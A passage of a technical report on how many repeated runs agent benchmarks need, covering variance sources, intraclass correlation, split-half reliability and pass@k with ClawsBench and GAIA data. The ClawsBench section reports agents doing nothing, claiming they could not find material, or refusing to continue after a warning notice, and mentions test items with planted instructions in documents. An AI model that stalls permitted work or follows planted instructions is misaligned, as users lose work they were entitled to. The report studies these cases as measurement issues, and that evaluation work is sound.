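# How many repeated runs per task an agent benchmark needs: split-half reliability, cluster bootstrap intervals and cost

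## Why one agent gets different scores on the same tasks

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, sending messages, querying a database or running code, and then choose its next step based on the result. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring each attempt. Developers use the scores to compare models, to check whether a change to a product helped, and to estimate how often an agent does something harmful. The same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so its score depends partly on luck, which complicates all these uses. Running every task several times and averaging the results reduces the effect of luck, but each extra run takes more time and money, so evaluators have to decide how many runs to do.

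Terminology varies between authors. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and calls each attempt a trial. This report uses "run" for one attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start. A grader scores the run, often by checking the outcome, which is the state of the world after the agent finishes. If the task is to book a flight, for example, the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database, not whether the agent said it booked the flight.

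The software around the model, called the harness, also affects the result, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness. A condition is one fixed combination of model, harness and instructions. The number of times each task is run under one condition is the repeats per task, or k.

### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. In an example with four possible tokens from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the most likely one has a 64 per cent chance of being drawn at temperature 1, 87 per cent at 0.5 and 45 per cent at 2. So even when one token is clearly the most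 likely, the software picks a different one fairly often, and a long run contains thousands of draws.

A different token can change the command an agent issues, whereas in a chatbot it often changes only the wording. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that requests an order lookup in one run and a handoff to a human in another. The two runs then receive different information, and every later step builds on it.

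Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one large open model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell the researchers about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

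The cause is how companies serve models. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size changes with the load, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test the best version of the fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. Evaluators who rent a model over the internet usually cannot install such a fix.

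These tiny differences can change the final result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Their paper, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, shows two temperature-0 runs that were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". Their first commands differed, and only the second run fixed the bug.

Scores also vary for reasons outside the model. Web pages change, databases fill up, and calls to outside services fail. Some of this is slow drift, as the software a benchmark relies on changes after the benchmark's release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) lists drift among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate, and its audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, found some kind of defect in 28 of 89 tasks. Repeats do not help much against drift, since five runs made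 on one afternoon all use the same version of the software. Tests of conversational agents add another source of variation, because a second language model often plays the customer and its replies vary too. If a language model also does the grading, the same run can receive different scores.

Time limits also make scores vary, because a slow run can fail a task that a faster run would pass. Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat this as measurement noise. For version 4.0, they gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and with that change the leading models rarely or never ran out of time.

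### The success probability of a task

Because so many causes can affect the result, it is convenient to treat each run as the toss of a weighted coin. The success probability of a task, p, is the share of runs a given agent would pass if it could attempt the task an unlimited number of times. It depends on both the task and the condition, so the same agent may have a p of 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on another. Evaluators can't observe p directly, but they can estimate it from a handful of runs.

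Suppose a toy benchmark has four tasks, and an agent's success probabilities on them are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Its true average score is 50 per cent. In a single run of the benchmark, the agent always fails the first task and passes the last, so its score depends on the middle two, which are like independent coin tosses. It scores 25 per cent with probability one quarter, 50 per cent with probability one half, and 75 per cent with probability one quarter. If two laboratories each run the benchmark once with this agent, there is a one in eight chance that one will publish a score of 25 per cent and the other 75 per cent.

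With five repeats per task, the two uncertain tasks contribute ten tosses instead of two. Scores of 25 and 75 are still possible, but the chance of getting either one falls to about 1 in 500, and the chance of a score from 45 to 55 is about two in three.

Three formulas make this general. The variance of a single pass/fail result, a measure of how widely it scatters, is

p(1 − p).

This variance is 0.25 for a task with p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero at p = 0 or 1. All the noise in the toy benchmark therefore comes from the two middle tasks. A task that every agent always passes adds no noise, but it also can't be used to distinguish agents, so Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five.

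The standard error is the typical distance between the measured share of passes and the true p. For one task with k repeats it is

√(p(1 − p)/k).

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many repeats. For the toy benchmark's average, we compute the standard error by adding the four variances, dividing the sum by k and by the square of the number of tasks, and taking the square root.

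| Repeats per task (k) | Standard error, one task with p = 0.5 | Standard error, average of the toy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 17.7 points |
| 5 | 22.4 points | 7.9 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 3.2 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval is then approximately

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error.

If an evaluator repeated the whole study many times and drew such an interval each time, about 95 out of 100 intervals would contain the true value. With five repeats, the interval extends 15.5 points either side of the toy average. For a single coin-toss task, it extends 44 points either side, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about that task's true score.

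Evaluators don't know the true p, so in practice they put the measured share of passes into the formula, which makes the result unreliable when that share is at or near 0 or 1. Five passes out of five give a standard error of zero, yet a task with p = 0.8 produces five straight passes about a third of the time. The interval also reflects only the random variation between runs on these four tasks, and leaves out the variation that comes from which tasks were picked.

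Some published measures of consistency depend on k in a less obvious way. Princeton's *Methodology*, a page defining the metrics of the university's agent-evaluation framework, includes an "outcome consistency" score. To score a task, the framework divides the variance observed among its runs by p(1 − p), using the measured share for p, and subtracts the result from 1. If all the runs agree, the variance is zero and the task scores 1. If they disagree, the variance is always larger than p(1 − p), because the framework divides by k − 1 instead of k when computing it. It is twice as large with two runs and a quarter larger with five. The subtraction then gives a negative number, and because the framework does not let the score fall below zero, the task in effect scores 0. An agent with an even chance of passing a task therefore scores 1 on it half the time with two runs, but only about 6 per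 cent of the time with five.

### ClawsBench

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive to test agents on office work. They chose five repeats per task after a pilot with 30.

Each imitation service keeps its data in a database that starts every run of a task from the same snapshot. A program grades each run by comparing the database before and after. This design removes several of the causes above: changes in live data, improvisation by a simulated user, and grading by a language model. Sampling, numerical differences and time limits remain. The larger models had 900 seconds per task. With full instructions on OpenClaw, one of the four harnesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of time in 30 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

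Of the 44 tasks, 20 are non-safety tasks, which require only competent work. In one, the agent has to read an on-call schedule in Docs, check Calendar for people on leave, read a discussion of swaps in Slack and post the corrected rota. No agent solved it under any condition. The other 24 are safety tasks, which contain an opportunity to do harm. For example, a document under review may contain a comment telling the agent to delete a section, or a clean-up of inactive Slack members may remove someone who is on holiday.

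Li and colleagues tested six models with and without two kinds of help. One was "skills", which are reference notes on how to operate each service, and the other was a "meta prompt" of ten rules of conduct. They skipped some combinations because the stronger models were expensive, which left 33 conditions. With 44 tasks and five repeats each, that makes 7,260 runs. Infrastructure failures spoiled 36, leaving 7,224.

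Non-safety tasks earn a score from 0 to 1. Safety tasks earn a score from −1 to 1, with negative scores for harmful actions such as leaking confidential files. An agent that does nothing gets 0. Three metrics summarise the results for a condition:

- The task success rate is the share of runs of non-safety tasks that score at least 0.8.
- The unsafe action rate is the share of runs of safety tasks that score below zero.
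- The safe completion rate is the share of runs of safety tasks that score at least 0.8.

The unsafe action rate and the safe completion rate need not add up to 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, with both kinds of help, had an unsafe action rate of 23 per cent and a safe completion rate of 50 per cent. In the remaining 27 per cent of runs, it took no recorded unsafe action but didn't finish the task.

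Under the same condition, the 44 tasks look much like the toy benchmark. The agent passed 22 of them in at least 60 per cent of runs and 16 in none. The other six fell in between, in what Li and colleagues call the "lottery" tier. These labels are rough because each task was run only five times. A task with p = 0.5 passes at least three of five runs half the time, and so counts as "reliable". A task with p = 0.2 fails all five about a third of the time, and so counts as never passed. The number of tasks with uncertain results is therefore probably well above six.

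### Unable or careful

An agent can have a low unsafe action rate because it does nothing. Without skills or a meta prompt, Opus on OpenClaw scored zero on unsafe action rate, task success rate and safe completion rate. When asked to forward a project update that contained confidential material, it replied that it could not find the update and could not send email, so nothing leaked. An agent that does nothing also gets the same safety score on every run, so steady scores on a safety metric are not evidence of good judgement.

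The safe completion rate helps to separate the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro with both kinds of help had an unsafe action rate of 10 per cent and a safe completion rate of 48 per cent, meaning the share of runs in which it did the work and avoided the trap. GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe action rate of the fully equipped models on OpenClaw, at 7 per cent, partly because it refused to continue in 39 runs across 21 tasks after a service displayed the notice "Authentication is disabled". On the Codex harness, the same model continued past this notice, and its unsafe action rate was 10 per cent.

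Even together, the two safety metrics don't capture whether an agent had a good reason for not completing a task. Opus, again without help, declined to remove inactive members from a Slack channel because it reasoned that people on leave should not be penalised. That reasoning was sound, but Opus scored zero, the same as an agent that never found the channel.

### Three meanings of "stable"

When evaluators report that some number of repeats gives stable results, they may be answering any of three questions.

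A team trying to find out which tasks its agent gets wrong needs each task's score to stay much the same if the study is repeated. The 44-point margin above shows how hard that is to achieve with five runs.

An agent's average over all the tasks is more repeatable than its scores on individual tasks, because good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another.

The ranking of several agents may change in a rerun, depending on how far apart their scores are. With both kinds of help on OpenClaw, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had task success rates of 63 and 39 per cent, so a rerun on the same tasks is very unlikely to reverse their order. GLM-5 had a rate of 60 per cent, and an ordinary rerun could put it ahead of Opus.

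## Measuring how much of the variation is noise between runs

Suppose an evaluator repeatedly picks a random task from a benchmark, runs an agent on it once, and records 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. These scores vary because some tasks are harder than others for this agent, and because the agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, and the rest is run noise. An evaluator can use the ICC in the Spearman–Brown formula to work out how quickly extra repeats make task scores more reliable, and in the design effect to work out how much to widen a confidence interval built from several runs of each task.

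### Splitting the variance in two

Write μ for the average success probability over the tasks. One run of a randomly chosen task is a coin toss with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). That total splits exactly into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p) over tasks.

The variance of p across tasks is the between-task variance, and the average of p(1 − p) is the run noise. To check the split, note that the average of p(1 − p) equals μ minus the average of p², while the variance of p equals the average of p² minus μ². Adding the two leaves μ − μ², which is μ(1 − μ). The intraclass correlation is then

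ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + run noise).

An agent can average 50% on two benchmarks that differ completely in how much of the variation is noise between runs. On benchmark A, the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, so all the variation is noise. On benchmark B, it always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half, so none of the variation is noise. The four-task toy benchmark from the previous section falls between these extremes.

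| Benchmark | Success probabilities | Average | Between-task variance | Run noise | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | half 0, half 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Toy | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

On benchmark B, the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so one run is enough to measure how it does on that task. On benchmark A, the agent does equally well on every task on average, so any differences between tasks after one run of each are noise.

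If an evaluator picks tasks at random and runs each one twice, the ICC is the correlation between the two results, which is why its name includes the word "correlation". This holds because two runs of a task have only its success probability in common, so their covariance equals the between-task variance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this step.

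The ICC can be fairly low even when tasks differ widely in difficulty, because results can still vary a lot between runs of the same task. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population in which three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.2 and one quarter have p = 0.8. The between-task variance is 0.0675 out of a total of 0.2275, so the ICC is only 0.30.

### GAIA and FRAMES, 64 runs per question

Researchers in psychology and medicine have long used the ICC to check whether raters or repeated tests agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA tests general assistants at three levels of difficulty, with questions that call for web searches, calculation and other tools. FRAMES asks questions whose answers draw on several documents. The team ran almost every agent 64 times on each question, counted any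 run longer than 120 seconds as wrong, and had a language model compare the answers with the correct ones.

On the full GAIA validation set, they tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

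Because of cost, the team used a random sample of 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions. Across eight setups, the ICC ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search. The range was narrower for seven models compared on 50 GAIA questions, from 0.671 to 0.772. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent was expensive, so the team ran it only 8 times per question. Its ICC was 0.621 on the whole GAIA set and 0.664 on 100 FRAMES questions.

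In most of these tests, run noise made up between a quarter and a little under half of the variance. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it made up 70 per cent.

Mustahsan and colleagues also recomputed the GAIA values from 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 runs per question. All six series decline as runs are added. GPT-5 on Level 1 falls from 0.797 with two runs to 0.774 with 64, and GPT-4o on Level 3 falls from 0.428 to 0.304. They treated the number of runs at which a series levels off as the number an evaluator needs, and so advise that 8 to 16 runs are enough for structured tasks, while complex reasoning needs 32 or more.

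### Why the values fall as runs are added

Most of the decline comes from the way the paper estimates between-task variance, which is to take the variance of the tasks' observed scores. With k runs per task, an observed score is an average of k results and still contains some luck. The variance of that luck is the run noise divided by k. On average, therefore, the estimate equals

true between-task variance + run noise / k.

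The tasks in Benchmark A are identical, but with two runs per task, about a quarter of them score 0, half score 0.5 and a quarter score 1. The variance of those scores is 0.125, so the uncorrected formula gives an ICC of 0.125/(0.125 + 0.25), or 0.33, when the true value is 0. It gives 0.17 with five runs and 0.015 with 64. This apparent convergence is due only to the error shrinking as the number of runs grows.

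Mustahsan and colleagues note that the between-question variance is overestimated when each question has few runs. They call this regression to the mean and recommend more runs. The size of the excess is known, so they could have subtracted it instead.

The following check is this report's own calculation from their published figures. Take the 64-run ICC as the true value, and let r = ICC/(1 − ICC), the ratio of between-task variance to run noise. With k runs, the uncorrected formula should then give about

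(r + 1/k) / (1 + r + 1/k).

For GPT-5 on Level 1, r is 0.774/0.226, or 3.42. Two runs should therefore give 3.92/4.92, or 0.797, which matches the value in the paper.

| Level and model | 2 runs, predicted | 2 runs, reported | 8 runs, predicted | 8 runs, reported | 64 runs, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.584 | 0.587 | 0.561 |
| 1, GPT-5 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
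| 2, GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.662 |
| 2, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.745 |
| 3, GPT-4o | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.360 | 0.341 | 0.304 |
| 3, GPT-5 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.629 |

In five of the six rows, the prediction is within 0.01 of the reported value at both two and eight runs. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where the bias alone would have produced a steeper decline than the one reported. This row also has the least information. Two runs of 26 questions at 6.6 per cent accuracy produce three or four passes in total, so the estimate depends heavily on which questions were passed.

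So the levelling off is weak support for the advice about 8, 16 or 32 runs. The same curve would appear on any benchmark, and would take longest to flatten where run noise is large compared with between-task variance, as it is for GPT-4o on Level 3. The advice is also about how many runs are needed to estimate the ICC, not how many are needed to measure an agent's success rate.

### The corrected estimate

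The remedy is to estimate the luck and subtract it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, does this for estimates of model ability. Noisy estimates spread out more than the true abilities do, so the chapter subtracts the average squared standard error from their variance. For n tasks with k runs each, the equivalent method is a one-way analysis of variance:

1. For each task, compute the variance of its k results, dividing by k − 1. Average these over the tasks to get the run noise, W.
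2. Compute the variance of the n task scores, dividing by n − 1. Call it V.
3. Subtract the leftover luck. The between-task variance is V − W/k.
4. The ICC is (V − W/k) / (V − W/k + W).

The method needs at least two runs per task, since W can't be estimated from a single run. With five runs per task, as in ClawsBench, step 3 subtracts a fifth of the run noise from V. The result can be slightly negative when the tasks are about equally hard, and evaluators usually report that as zero.

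Applying the correction to the published GAIA values removes nearly all of the drift. In the same five rows, the corrected two-run estimate is within 0.02 of the corrected 64-run estimate. The gap is larger for GPT-4o on Level 3, where the corrected two-run estimate is 0.20 and the corrected 64-run estimate is 0.30.

That doesn't make two runs enough, because an estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. A standard approximation for the standard error of the ICC is

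(1 − ICC) × (1 + (k − 1) × ICC) × √(2 / (k(k − 1)(n − 1))).

The formula assumes normally distributed data, so it is only a rough guide for pass/fail results. With 26 tasks and an ICC of 0.63, as for GPT-5 on Level 3, it gives a standard error of about 0.12 for two runs, 0.08 for eight and 0.07 for 64. Going from 8 runs to 64 costs eight times as much and barely reduces the standard error. Keeping 8 runs and using four times as many tasks would halve it to 0.04.

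The number of tasks matters so much because the between-task variance has to be estimated from n success probabilities, one per task. Even if an evaluator knew all 26 of them exactly, another 26 questions of the same kind would have a somewhat different spread. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of 0.03 or less. By the approximation, reaching that at an ICC of 0.65 takes about 372 tasks with two runs each, 151 with eight, and 116 even with unlimited runs.

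Runs made in one batch may also miss some of the noise. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, giving an ICC of 0.78. A minority of tasks produced most of the noise. The median task's scores had a standard deviation of 0.007, while 25 per cent of tasks changed between the benchmark's pass, partial and fail bands across runs.

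The team then made a separate set of five runs on 50 of the same tasks with the same configuration, and 23 tasks (46 per cent) changed band. About 13 would have done so at the earlier rate. The paper does not identify a cause for the increase. An ICC estimated from one batch of runs may therefore be too high for the next.

### Why a low value is not a bad grade for the agent

Mustahsan and colleagues treat the ICC as a score for how consistent an agent is. They take their thresholds from a guideline for reliability research, in which 0.75 or more is "good" and less than 0.5 is "poor". They also suggest using the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy.

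The tiebreaker works if both agents attempted the same tasks and had the same accuracy, μ. The total variance μ(1 − μ) is then the same for both, so the agent with the higher ICC must have less run noise. If the accuracies differ, the agent with the higher ICC can have more run noise.

On GAIA Level 3, for example, GPT-5's results varied about twice as much from run to run as GPT-4o's, even though its ICC was roughly double. Run noise, μ(1 − μ)(1 − ICC), was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, which was steady because it failed nearly every time. The paper presents the higher ICC as a dramatic gain in consistency, but the ICC rose because GPT-5 did well on some questions and badly on others, which raised the between-task variance from 0.019 to 0.160.

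The choice of tasks can change the ICC even if the agent stays the same. Removing the always-failed and always-passed tasks from the toy benchmark leaves two tasks with p = 0.5, and the ICC drops from 0.5 to 0. Dropping the tasks that every recent model always solves, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers did, tends to lower the ICC for those models.

A low ICC can come from an erratic agent or from tasks that are about equally hard for it. For example, an agent that passes each task 95 per cent of the time has an ICC of 0, even though most users would call it dependable.

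### Measures that do describe the agent

Two common metrics start from the success probability of each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The k in these names need not equal the number of repeats per task, so the formulas below use m for the number of attempts:

pass@m = 1 − (1 − p)^m

pass^m = p^m.

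Evaluators compute each metric for each task and then average the results across tasks. Pass@k suits a user who can check the results and retry, such as a programmer with good tests, while pass^k suits a service that has to get the same job right every time.

Raising the observed share of passes to the power m overstates pass^m on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of m runs in which every run passed. If an agent passes three of five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.30, whereas squaring 3/5 gives 0.36. Nine of the ten pairs contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.90.

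Milletarì and Kundu used both metrics to compare Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on about 500 simulated business tasks. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas. Pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly, while the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

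A third measure is outcome consistency, the Princeton score described in the previous section. The formula given there mistakenly gave a task a score of zero if any two runs disagreed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced it with (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed share of passes. This equals 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25, where 0.25 is the largest possible value of p̂(1 − p̂). A task with three passes out of five now scores 0.04, and one with four scores 0.36.

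The new formula still gives agents scores that are too high on average when there are few runs. A task with p = 0.5 should score 0, but with five runs, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, it scores 0.2 on average.

The table gives the true values of these measures for four benchmarks on which the ICC is either 0 or 1.

| Success probabilities | ICC | pass^2 | pass@2 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
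| all 0.5 (benchmark A) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| half 0, half 1 (benchmark B) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| all 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| all 0.05 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

Outcome consistency is equally high for an agent that nearly always passes and one that nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent on the harder levels of GAIA, probably because they failed those questions every time. Outcome consistency therefore needs to be reported with the success rate. Pass^k reflects the success rate, but a low value doesn't show whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each run.

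Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) report both outcome consistency and the ICC in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They ran 432 configurations of an agent five times each on four scientific tasks, varying features such as the model, the time limit and the information in the instructions. They use the corrected method to compute an ICC that compares configurations instead of tasks, so it measures the share of variance in scores that comes from changing the configuration.

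On a set of astronomy questions, outcome consistency was 0.905 and the ICC was 0.29. These measures differ slightly because outcome consistency here depends only on whether a run beat a minimum score, while the ICC uses the score itself. But the low ICC is probably due largely to how similar the configurations were in practice. The agent used the same specialist astronomy model in 99.8 per cent of runs, and average accuracy stayed close to what that model achieves by itself. With so little difference between configurations, even modest noise between runs made up most of the variance.

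## Split-half reliability of per-task scores

The intraclass correlation describes how informative a single run of each task is. Averaging several runs removes some of the noise. The reliability of the resulting scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between tasks, where a task's score is the share of its k runs that the agent passed. A reliability of 1 means a second study would give every task the same score, while 0 means the tasks' scores differ only by luck and a second study would put them in an unrelated order.

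An evaluator could measure reliability by repeating the whole study and correlating the two sets of task scores. Split-half reliability estimates it from a single study by dividing the runs into two smaller studies.

### The procedure

1. Run each task k times under one condition, where k is an even number.
2. For each task, put a random half of the runs in one group and the rest in another.
3. Compute each task's score in each group.
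4. Compute the correlation r, across tasks, between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated.
5. Each half has only k/2 runs, so r is too low for scores based on all k. Correct it upward to 2r/(1 + r).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times with new random halves, and average the corrected values.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks ten times each and passes them 0, 4, 5, 9 and 10 times. Two of the many possible splits are:

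| Task | Passes in 10 runs | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Correlation r | | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Corrected, 2r/(1 + r) | | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Both splits use the same fifty runs, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.86 comes only from which runs happened to land in each half. Averaging over many splits removes this variation.

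Splitting the runs leaves every task in both halves. Splitting the tasks instead tests whether agents keep their scores on different tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) split the tasks for 24 leaderboard entries and reports a reliability of 0.99, although only 80 per cent of its single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that reliability depends on what the evaluator is ranking. A later section covers the ranking of agents.

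### The Spearman–Brown formula

The correction in step 5 is a special case of the Spearman–Brown formula, which follows from one assumption: an observed score is a true score plus independent noise. For a task, the true score is its success probability. Write T for the between-task variance and W for the run noise. As in the previous section, task scores averaged over m runs have variance T + W/m, so their reliability is

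R = T / (T + W/m).

Two halves with m runs each, like two single runs of a task, share only the task's success probability, so their covariance is T. Dividing by the variance of each half gives a correlation of T/(T + W/m), which equals R. The uncorrected correlation between two halves of five runs is therefore the reliability of a five-run score.

With n times as many runs, the noise term shrinks to W/(nm). The definition of R gives W/m = T(1 − R)/R, and substituting this into the new reliability gives the general formula:

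new R = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R).

Setting n = 2 gives the correction in step 5. A fraction such as n = 1/2 gives the reliability of a shorter study. If the starting value is the reliability of a single run, which is the intraclass correlation, n is the number of runs per task.

Each extra run raises reliability by less than the one before. On the four-task toy benchmark, where the intraclass correlation is 0.5, reliability is 0.67 with two runs, 0.83 with five, 0.91 with ten and 0.97 with thirty.

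The formula comes from intelligence testing, where it let psychologists estimate a test's reliability from its two halves after giving the test only once. William Brown's *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* (1910) and an article by Charles Spearman appeared side by side in the same issue of the *British Journal of Psychology*. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (1997), writes that they apparently arrived at the result independently. *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, a text on tests for hiring, attributes the formula to Spearman and says that people "erroneously" named it after Brown.

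### Why the halves are random

Splitting ten runs into the first five and the last five, or into odd- and even-numbered runs, would be simpler. Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*, tested such shortcuts on data from four psychological experiments. In one, the stop-signal task, 45 people each did 600 trials in which they had to respond quickly but hold back when a signal appeared. Comparing the first half of the trials with the second gave a reliability of 0.74, while 10,000 random splits averaged 0.90.

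The value is low because people learn or tire during a session, so they are in different states in the two halves. An odd-even split balances early and late trials but can coincide with a pattern in the design. In the stop-signal task, each response changed the timing of the next stop signal. The odd-even estimate was 0.88, and it rose to 0.96 when Pronk and colleagues balanced the halves for trial type.

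The third reason is luck. The middle 95 per cent of the random splits in that experiment gave reliability estimates from 0.83 to 0.96, so an evaluator who makes only one split could report almost any value in that range. Pronk and colleagues cite a recommendation to use at least 5,000 splits.

An agent's results can depend on when each run happens, even if it starts every run afresh and so doesn't learn or tire. A provider may be overloaded in the evening, or a harness may send alternate runs to two servers. Splitting the runs into halves at random mixes runs from these different conditions in each half.

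Pronk and colleagues also discuss Monte Carlo splitting, which draws two full-length sets of trials with replacement. It needs no upward correction, and they recommend it on theoretical grounds for scores that are not simple averages. Its serious drawback for agent runs is that the same run can land in both sets and make their scores agree. On benchmark A from the previous section, where every task has p = 0.5 and the true reliability is 0, it would give an estimate of about 0.53 with ten runs. In the noisiest of the four experiments, Monte Carlo splitting gave a correlation of 0.20, while ordinary random halves gave −0.10. Success rates are simple averages, so ordinary random halves suit them.

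A negative result like that −0.10 means the halves have nothing measurable in common. The correction makes negative values more negative, turning −0.5 into −2, so researchers usually report zero instead. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) uses a version of the formula that averages the corrected values over all splits, then replaces a negative average with zero.

An evaluator can also estimate reliability without splitting the runs, by computing the intraclass correlation with the corrected method and putting it into the Spearman–Brown formula. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used both methods on the same data, in which about 30 people had described the meaning of each word. For 236 abstract words, 1,000 random splits gave a reliability of 0.909 and the formula gave 0.916. For 119 concrete words, the values were 0.968 and 0.969.

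### The ClawsBench pilot

Li and colleagues used split-half reliability to choose the number of repeats for ClawsBench. Their pilot tested only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest of their six models, on Google's Gemini CLI harness with skills but no meta prompt. The agent attempted 40 of the 44 tasks 30 times each, for a total of 1,200 runs. The team also read these runs to find the recurring mistakes that the meta prompt's ten rules address.

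For k = 10, 20 and 30, they drew k of each task's 30 runs at random, split them into halves and followed the steps above, 1,000 times for each k. The table gives the average corrected reliability, with the standard deviation across the 1,000 splits in brackets.

| k | Runs in each half | Task success | Unsafe actions | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.933 (0.036) | 0.843 (0.060) | 0.897 (0.049) |
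| 20 | 10 | 0.966 (0.017) | 0.917 (0.030) | 0.947 (0.025) |
| 30 | 15 | 0.977 (0.012) | 0.943 (0.020) | 0.964 (0.016) |

Unsafe actions have the lowest reliability at every k. Increasing the runs from 10 to 30 raises it by 0.10, but raises the reliability of task success by only 0.04.

Li and colleagues chose five repeats for the main study as a compromise between cost and reliability. They pointed to the k = 10 row, where each half has five runs and split-half reliability is 0.93 for task success and at least 0.84 for the other two metrics. Thirty repeats would have raised the planned total from 7,260 runs to 43,560.

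### Reliability with five repeats

The k = 10 row does not give the reliability of five repeats. The correlation between the two halves did describe five-run scores, but the upward correction then converted it into the reliability of ten-run scores. Solving R = 2r/(1 + r) for r undoes the correction:

r = R / (2 − R).

For task success this gives 0.933/1.067, or 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.73 for unsafe actions and 0.81 for safe completion. Li and colleagues do not publish these values, but applying the general formula with n = 1/6 to the k = 30 row provides a check on them. Applying it with n = 1/10 to the k = 10 row gives the reliability of a single run.

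| Metric | One run (derived) | Five runs, from k = 10 (derived) | Five runs, from k = 30 (derived) | Ten runs (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.933 |
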